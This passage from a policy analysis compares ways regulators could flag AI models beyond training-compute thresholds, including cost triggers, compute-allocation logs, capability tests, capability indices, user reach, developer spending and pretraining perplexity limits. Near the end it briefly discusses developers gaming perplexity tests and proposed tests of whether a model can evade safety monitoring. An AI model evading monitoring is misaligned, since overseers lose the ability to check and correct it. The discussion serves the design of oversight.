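Cost can reveal work that compute totals miss. A developer that buys text from another company's model may not know how many operations it took to generate, but does know the price. If the developer buys 10¹² tokens at $10 per million, it pays $10 million, while training an 8-billion-parameter student model on them costs about $34,000 at the 2024 price of compute. A cost trigger that included purchased data would count the $10 million.

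Erben and colleagues consider cost thresholds feasible but see little advantage in them. Regulators would have to decide whether to include salaries and experiments, and published cost estimates are very uncertain. As chips improve, computation also gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so after five years a fixed budget buys about 4.5 times as many operations. A fixed cost threshold would therefore become less strict unless the regulator kept lowering it.

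These are good reasons not to replace the compute threshold with a cost threshold, but weaker reasons not to use both. A cost threshold has a harder problem, which is that the step that causes a structural miss can be cheap by any measure, as it was for DeepSeek's student models. A company that already owns a teacher model also pays no one else for its outputs.

### Reports with separate lines

A developer could report separate compute figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, auxiliary models and failed runs. The regulator could then calculate the total under several definitions, and wouldn't need to ask for new figures whenever it changed the rules. It could also see when two models had the same total but very different breakdowns across these activities.

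An entry could be useful even without a compute figure. If a developer reports that it trained a model on a trillion tokens from another company's model but does not know how much compute was used to generate them, the regulator learns that the developer's model may be more capable than its compute total suggests.

To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let a developer leave activities out of its detailed records if together they take less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. They chose 20% because it is slightly larger than the typical error in their compute estimates. That cutoff makes sense for checking total compute, but it could leave out what regulators most need to know, such as the reinforcement learning that made o1 much better at reasoning.

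In an even smaller example from Erben and colleagues, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained a version of Tülu, a model with 405 billion parameters, to prefer better answers. This took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for the original model, and raised its average score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain was modest, but Erben and colleagues acknowledge that techniques that use similarly little compute can greatly improve particular abilities. A report should therefore list every method that could matter for capability, but it needs exact compute figures only for those that used a lot of compute.

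### Checking one estimate against another

A regulator can compare an estimate based on a model's design with one based on hardware records. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the number of parameters and tokens. Its records show that 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, ran for 60 days at 40% utilisation. The hardware-based total is

4,000 × (5.184 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

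close to the reported figure. If the chips had run for 120 days, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵, and the regulator could ask what else they were doing. The answer might be a failed run, the sampling of answers for reinforcement learning, or a second model.

This comparison can't detect small amounts of cheating. Across 23 models with enough public information, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. An earlier analysis they cite found differences of up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a false report, so a developer who left out half its compute could easily pass. A dishonest developer could also invent matching figures for both methods.

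Unusual designs add further uncertainty. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the design-based formula could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, a type of model that stores each parameter in one bit. They get 0.16 by dividing 6 by the roughly 38-fold energy saving per operation. This adjustment would reduce a total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 5 × 10²³, far below the EU's threshold. But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations, and elsewhere they recommend counting all operations equally regardless of precision.

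### The 30% margin near the threshold

If the provider in the invented project reports 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Commission's 30% margin means the true total could be anywhere from 7.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.37 × 10²⁵. The true total is certain to be below the threshold only if the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10²⁴, and certain to be above it only if the reported figure is above about 1.43 × 10²⁵. Between those figures, the Commission can't tell from the report alone whether the model exceeds the threshold.

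Suppose a provider estimates a model's training compute at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the model's design and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP from hardware records. It may use either method, so it has an obvious incentive to choose the lower figure. Erben and colleagues would require it to report both and use an average, but their study is inconsistent about which one. The main text recommends the geometric mean, 1.02 × 10²⁵, which puts the model above the 10²⁵ threshold, while the annex recommends the harmonic mean, 9.9 × 10²⁴, which puts it below.

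Better estimates would mainly settle disputes about ordinary models near the threshold, and would do little to reveal structural misses.

### Outside evidence and what remains hidden

Regulators need evidence that doesn't come from the developer. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things that inspectors can verify now or soon. The methods include human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, and mechanisms built into hardware.

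Cloud companies already collect some of this evidence for billing. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network and uses them for weeks is probably training a large model. A developer could divide the work among several suppliers, but Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies' data could probably reveal workloads split or modified to avoid regulation. Erben and colleagues point to a legal obstacle, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Cloud records are also less independent when the cloud company and the AI developer belong to the same group.

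Some compute does not appear in the developer's own hardware records. When a developer buys answers from another company's model, the computation runs on that company's chips. An undeclared data centre would also be missing from these records, though regulators might find it through chip sales, energy use, satellite images or a whistleblower.

Erben and colleagues also propose comparing a model's benchmark scores with its reported compute and investigating models that do unusually well. They intend this as a test for false reports, but it might be more useful for finding models that a compute threshold misses even when developers count honestly. A distilled model or one improved by reinforcement learning, for example, could score unusually well for its reported compute. The regulator would then have a reason to examine the model, whether or not the report was false.

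### Logging all of a company's compute

There is no common standard for recording compute, which makes it harder to audit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the problem with financial accounting. Standard accounting rules let a business combine records from several banks into one set of accounts, which outsiders can compare with those of other businesses.

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed regular public accounts of how AI companies use their compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research needs such accounts, because companies could otherwise do the restricted work on unmonitored chips. The purpose is to slow the development of more capable AI, not to decide whether a particular model deserves scrutiny.

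A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how the accounts would work. A company would log every chip-hour, recording the type of chip, the time, who ran the job, and what code, data or model the job used. For inference, the log would also record whether the outputs later went into training. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the work into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

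In their example, 66% of a company's compute goes to improving capabilities, counting the small part of customer inference that later feeds into training. Serving customers takes 19%, safeguards and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle. In a companion post, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share for capability research at 15% and roughly estimate that doing so from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. The group's August post, *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project), had suggested requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference during a temporary pause.

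These logs would make some exclusions unnecessary. They would count the compute used for failed runs, reward models and unreleased teacher models as capability research, so nobody would have to divide it among the models it helped produce. But the totals cover a company's compute over a period, so they don't show which model is dangerous.

They are also too coarse to reveal a single training run. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. That is only about 4% of the 168 million chip-hours that a company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s has every two weeks. Dean and Larsen estimate that their method could have an error of about 6% even with strong auditing. If that is a share of all the company's compute, the error could be larger than a whole training run at the EU's threshold. An auditor would need to search the detailed log for individual models.

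Another weakness, which Dean and Larsen recognise, is that companies might label capability research as something else or move it to outside computers that the log does not cover. They suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 projects chosen at random from the work said to be unrelated to capabilities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful work as capability research, since mistakenly exempting it would do more harm than mistakenly including it.

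Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for a cap on total research compute, where small items barely affect the sum, but it would exclude the evidence needed to identify kinds of model that compute thresholds cannot flag.

A later post, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), compares caps on research compute with a rule making companies use older models for AI research. It rates the caps as about equally good or slightly better, and argues that the best policy would combine the two. Both measures limit the pace of development, so a regulator would still need another way to choose which finished models to examine.

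### Which misses accounting can fix

Better accounting can include the compute used to make distilled models and models improved by reinforcement learning. A developer can record the compute used to train the teacher model, generate its text and run each stage of post-training, though the teacher's owner may have to supply some of the figures. Adding these figures up will flag some models distilled from large teachers. Most reinforcement learning still uses too little compute to push a model over the threshold, so the regulator has to check the separate entries as well as the total.

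A record completed before release cannot include the compute that users will later use to run the model. A developer could declare the largest reasoning budget that its own service allows, but anyone who downloads an open model can let it reason for longer.

The compute counted for biological design tools may already cover the whole development project. Even if AlphaFold 2's developers had used ten times as much compute on failed runs and experiments as on training the model, the project's total would have been about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's threshold.

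## Designating models by criteria other than compute

Regulators can also flag a model for what it can do, how many people use it or who built it, as EU law already allows. Under the American state laws, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer is not a frontier model, however capable or popular it becomes.

### The EU's designation route

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A model also falls into the category if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. According to the Commission's FAQ, this power exists for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific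 panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.

Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the types of input and output, including special types such as biological sequences
- benchmark and test results, including the number of tasks the model can do without further training, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use
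- its reach among businesses
- the number of registered end users

The Annex does not weight these criteria and sets a numerical threshold for only one of them. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, but the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it.

The Commission could use test results to designate a distilled model or one improved by reinforcement learning. The entry on autonomy and tools gives the Commission a reason to examine what a model does with a large inference budget. The mention of biological sequences is of limited use, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

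An alert from the panel must set out the facts and the reasons for concern. The AI Office then informs the member states' representatives, and the Commission can request documents from the provider or evaluate the model. But someone has to notice the model first, because a provider below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone. Most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on their training process, data and compute, which the AI Office can request. Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from this requirement unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission may therefore lack the documents that would help it decide whether to end an open model's exemption, although it can download the model and test it.

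### Contesting a classification

A provider whose model meets the threshold can argue against the extra duties in its notification. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that had ignored them while waiting would already be in breach.

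When a model is below the compute threshold, the Commission has to justify designating it. Under Article 52, the provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision, but only by giving objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. A provider that thinks the Commission got the facts wrong in its original decision would have to go to the EU's courts.

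By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had designated any model this way. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should eventually appear there. The first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI laboratories rather than designation, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission may have opened a case without announcing it, though Stan reported that it has had the power to evaluate models and fine providers only since August.

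The Commission also lacks an agreed method. Its Joint Research Centre brought together 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to work out how to apply the Act's categories. This work produced six studies, including the one on compute thresholds by Erben and colleagues. Two others, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* and *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*, cover the main alternatives to compute. Another is about when a change in behaviour should make a modified model count as a new one. That test would suit reinforcement learning better than the one-third compute cutoff does. The series editors caution that many of these problems still have no widely accepted solution, and that the studies do not represent the Commission's position.

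### Capability tests

The most direct alternative to counting compute is to test what a model can do. A computer can grade some tests, but others need human participants. The Frontier Model Forum describes one such test for biological weapons, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, with or without a model's help. The testers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate.

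Such trials need many people. Suppose 50 novices work with the model and 50 without it, and 25% of the first group succeed compared with 10% of the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 30 percentage points. A trial of 100 people could therefore leave the regulator unsure whether the model had helped.

Final test results also come late. A developer can test partly trained versions, but it can't test the finished model until it has spent the money on training and perhaps announced a release date. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP knows before it rents any chips that the run will not trigger the EU's presumption, but it can't know how the model will score on a test of hacking ability. If its duties depend on that score, it may hire safety staff and prepare documents it turns out not to need, or find out shortly before release that the duties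 apply.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators had more warning of new abilities when these came mainly from scale, because they could track companies' use of scarce chips and energy. Developers can still use a compute threshold to tell in advance whether they will have extra duties. But when a model is improved by reinforcement learning that uses little compute, the threshold gives the regulator little idea of what the model will be able to do. Moving to capability tests would give developers of such models somewhat less legal certainty, with little loss of foresight for the regulator.

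A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, since a small token budget or active safeguards can hide it. A developer could therefore keep its model from being flagged by testing carelessly. A law that relied on tests would need to specify how much effort testers must make, and someone other than the developer would have to run or repeat the tests.

### Composite capability indices

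A regulator could combine many tests into a single score and flag every model above a cutoff. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Epoch AI's index does this using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its standard form,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

where p is the model's expected score on a benchmark, C its capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 1 should score 50%, one with a capability of 2 should score 73%, and one with a capability of 3 should score 88%. Fitting the formula to many models and benchmarks at once puts them all on one scale, even if no model has taken every test.

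This would help a regulator compare models whose developers report different benchmarks. It would also suit the EU's aim of finding models that match the most advanced ones, since the cutoff could be set a fixed distance below the best score and would rise as models improved.

The scores are not precise enough, though, for a cutoff that has to separate models only a few points apart. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model released in November 2025, a score of 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range spans 6.9 points, more than the 5 points between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. If the cutoff were 155, Google could reasonably argue that the model was below it, and the Commission could reasonably argue that it was above.

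The index's scale depends on modelling choices. The forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in ability as a rise from 85 to 100. It also warns that benchmarks depend partly on the models they measure. Two indices can therefore show the same jump because they share a measurement error.

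The biggest problem for the American state laws is that an index can hide a single dangerous skill. A model that scored 95% on a hacking test and 30% on nine other tests would have a simple average of 36.5%, far below that of a model that scored 80% on all ten, even though the first model would be better at hacking. Item response theory weights the tests differently but still reduces the scores to one number. A law about catastrophic harm would do better to flag any model that exceeds the cutoff on even one dangerous skill.

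### Market reach

The EU has already put an AI product under closer supervision because of its number of users, though under another law. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 and gave them until the end of November to comply. All three had passed the law's threshold of 45 million users. *EU designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox for enhanced Digital Services Act scrutiny* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) says that ChatGPT is classed as a very large search engine.

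That designation applies to a service, whose users are easier to count than a model's. OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT and keep the service's users, and many people use its models through other companies' products without an OpenAI account. Annex XIII counts registered users, so it could miss those people. It could also miss nearly all the users of an open model, because anyone can download and run it without registering.

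Reach, the number of people who use a model, is a sensible measure for harms that grow with that number, such as bad medical advice or dependence on a chatbot. If one answer in a million does serious harm, a service that gives a billion answers a day does serious harm a thousand times a day, even if its model is far from the frontier. Reach is known only after release, and the company that runs the service has the best figures.

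Designating models by their number of users works badly for harm that needs only one capable user. A protein-design tool with 300 users might be more dangerous than a homework assistant with 30 million. A threshold low enough to include the tool would also include thousands of ordinary products.

### The federal draft's tests of revenue and spending

Another approach is to designate developers by size instead of designating individual models. The three state laws already do this in part, because their heaviest duties depend on revenue. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Obernolte introduced that July, adds a test of how much a company spends on AI.

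| | State laws | FRONTIER Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Model covered | foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | the same |
| Developer that must write a risk framework | revenue above $500 million in the previous year | over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Higher tier | none | over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |

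The bill counts money spent on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, among other things. Independent organisations licensed by the government would assess developers in the higher tier.

Some companies would be large under one definition but not the other. Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI. Only the federal draft would treat it as a large developer. If it had instead earned $600 million a year and spent $900 million on AI over three years, only the state laws would. A laboratory that had raised and spent $3 billion without selling anything would not be large under either definition, because the federal draft requires revenue as well as spending.

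Spending is harder to keep below a threshold than a single model's compute total. A company still has to pay for work it moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning, failed experiments or an unreleased teacher model. Auditors already know how to check accounts, and spending figures are available before a model is finished.

The FRONTIER Act applies its financial tests only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. A company that stayed at the frontier with smaller training runs, as Kaplan thinks possible, would not count as a frontier developer under the Act even if it spent $20 billion. The risk framework that a large developer must write applies only to its frontier models, so it might not cover a distilled model below the threshold.

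The bill would also make it hard to correct a threshold that was too high. An official in the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of progress in algorithms and hardware, but could only raise them. Congress would have to pass a new law to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improved.

The draft covers one change in risk that involves no training. Releasing a model's parameters or adding a new feature may count as a "substantial modification", which calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Confusingly, the compute definition uses the same phrase for work whose operations count toward the total, and it isn't clear how many operations releasing the parameters would add.

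### Regulating developers instead of models

A rule could instead drop the compute test and cover every model made by any company that spends more than a set amount on AI. The argument for this is that a company's training methods, private teacher models, practice tasks and research staff can improve every model it makes. A regulator also wouldn't have to decide how much of a teacher model's compute to count toward a student model, or whether reinforcement learning had turned an existing model into a new one.

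A criterion based on a company's spending would also cover models that the company uses internally and never sells. A company could not avoid designation by training two models of 9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of one above the compute threshold, because its spending would be about the same.

Large companies make many harmless models, such as spam filters, and requiring a full risk assessment of every one would waste a lot of effort. Each company could instead keep a list of its models and briefly explain why most of them need no further tests. A regulator could then question the explanations that seem weak.

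The more serious objection is that small developers would not be covered. A university laboratory that builds a biological tool, or a hobbyist who distills a model, would fall far below a threshold of $1 billion. Lowering the threshold to $1 million would cover thousands of ordinary software companies but still miss the hobbyist.

Supporters of a developer-based rule could reply that student models need a teacher model, and that the best teachers belong to large companies, which the rule would cover. This would help if the rule required those companies to watch for mass copying of their models' answers, but the rule would still miss a protein-design tool that a university trained on public data. Rules for large developers therefore can't replace rules for dangerous tools, even if they work well for chatbots.

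### Training data and field

A regulator can judge a model's data and purpose before training begins, because the developer has to collect the data first. The proposed rules on dangerous viral data for biological tools work this way, and a similar approach could help with other models.

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU, even an openly released one, must publish a summary of the model's training content. If the summary named the models whose outputs were used in training, readers could identify a distilled model's teacher without calculating compute. Records of reinforcement learning could be just as useful. A developer that trains a model on 50,000 hacking exercises is clearly trying to make it better at hacking, even if the training adds only 1% to total compute.

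Outsiders can't easily check such a summary without seeing the data. The data also show what a developer tried to teach, which may differ from what the model learned. A company that makes defensive security software might use the same 50,000 exercises as an attacker. Developers of biological tools that do not count as general-purpose are also exempt from publishing a summary, though training data would be most informative for these models.

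### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed log-perplexity as a shared measure for comparing models from different companies. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token on text the model has not seen. Its exponential, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 on OpenAI's own code corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5.

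Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they will be. Developers would promise not to cross a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Someone at METR, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute as a basis for slowing AI development, because perplexity falls whether a developer uses more chips or better methods. A regulator could also use perplexity to decide which models to examine. This would correct one fault of training-compute thresholds, which can miss a model trained unusually efficiently, such as DeepSeek-V3.

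Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool, but Anthropic's reply objects to limits on loss, and its objections also apply to using loss to screen models. Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a limit would push them to use more reinforcement learning. Because loss gives only a lower bound on capability, a low loss is a good reason to flag a model, but a model with a high loss may still be capable and shouldn't be cleared on that basis.

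OpenAI's history shows how much a loss trigger could miss. Mowshowitz points out that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A trigger set a little below GPT-4's loss would have flagged GPT-4.5 and almost nothing else OpenAI released in that time, which included its first reasoning models.

#### Comparing losses between companies

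Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, and the second is close to the range Pachocki considers important. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would give both models the same figure.

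*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 language models from five families and found that differences in how models split text into tokens could change perplexity by up to 21.6%. OpenAI staff responded to the objection about tokens by saying that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that adjusting for tokens was not hard. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think that an outside body could build a shared test set fairly easily.

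A lower loss does not always mean more correct answers, even on the same text with the same tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows this mathematically. Suppose two models each answer three yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 51% every time, so it gets all three right, with an average loss of 0.67. The second gives the right answers probabilities of 95%, 95% and 40%. It gets the third question wrong, but its average loss is only 0.34 because it was confident about the other two.

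#### Gaming the measure

Larsen and colleagues describe how a developer could cheat on a perplexity test by training a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but could easily miss a subtler one. It may not even be clear whether a developer is cheating if it has a plausible reason to train a model to predict several tokens at a time. Auditors would need to read the training code, look at the data and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal hidden abilities.

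Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as part of a system for slowing AI development, because companies could improve the standard over time. But they doubt it would be enough on its own, because they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with several measures. Faisal lists a capability score measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Of these measures, the evasion tests would add the most to Annex XIII, which mentions a model's autonomy but not its ability to hide what it is doing.

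### How the criteria apply to the four kinds of model

The table assumes the regulator already knows the model exists and can get the information each criterion requires. "Yes" means the criterion would usually flag a dangerous model of that kind. Heavy inference never gets a "yes" because the danger depends partly on a user's later choices, which no test or record made before release can settle.

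| Criterion | Distilled model | Model improved by cheap reinforcement learning | Model given heavy inference compute | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Yes: they measure the student's own skills | Yes: they include gains from all training | Partly: only if testers use budgets as large as an attacker's | Partly: it needs specialised tests, and few have agreed pass marks |
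| Composite capability index | Partly: it finds strong all-round students but can hide one dangerous skill | Yes, if the gains are broad | Partly: the score depends on the testing budget | No: most tools can't take the benchmarks |
| Market reach | Partly: it finds popular services but not private copies | Partly, for the same reason | No: one user may be enough | No: most have few users |
| Developer revenue or spending | Partly: only if a large company made it and the rule covers all its models | Partly, for the same reason | Partly: it covers a large company's service but not open copies run elsewhere | No: universities and small firms make many of them |
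| Training data and field | Yes, if the developer must name the teacher | Partly: practice tasks show the aim but not the result | No: the data are the same for every user | Yes: dangerous biological data can trigger the rule |
| Pretraining loss | No, if the student learns from the teacher after pretraining | No: developers measure it before reinforcement learning | No: inference does not change it | No: loss on text or code says nothing about skill with proteins or DNA |
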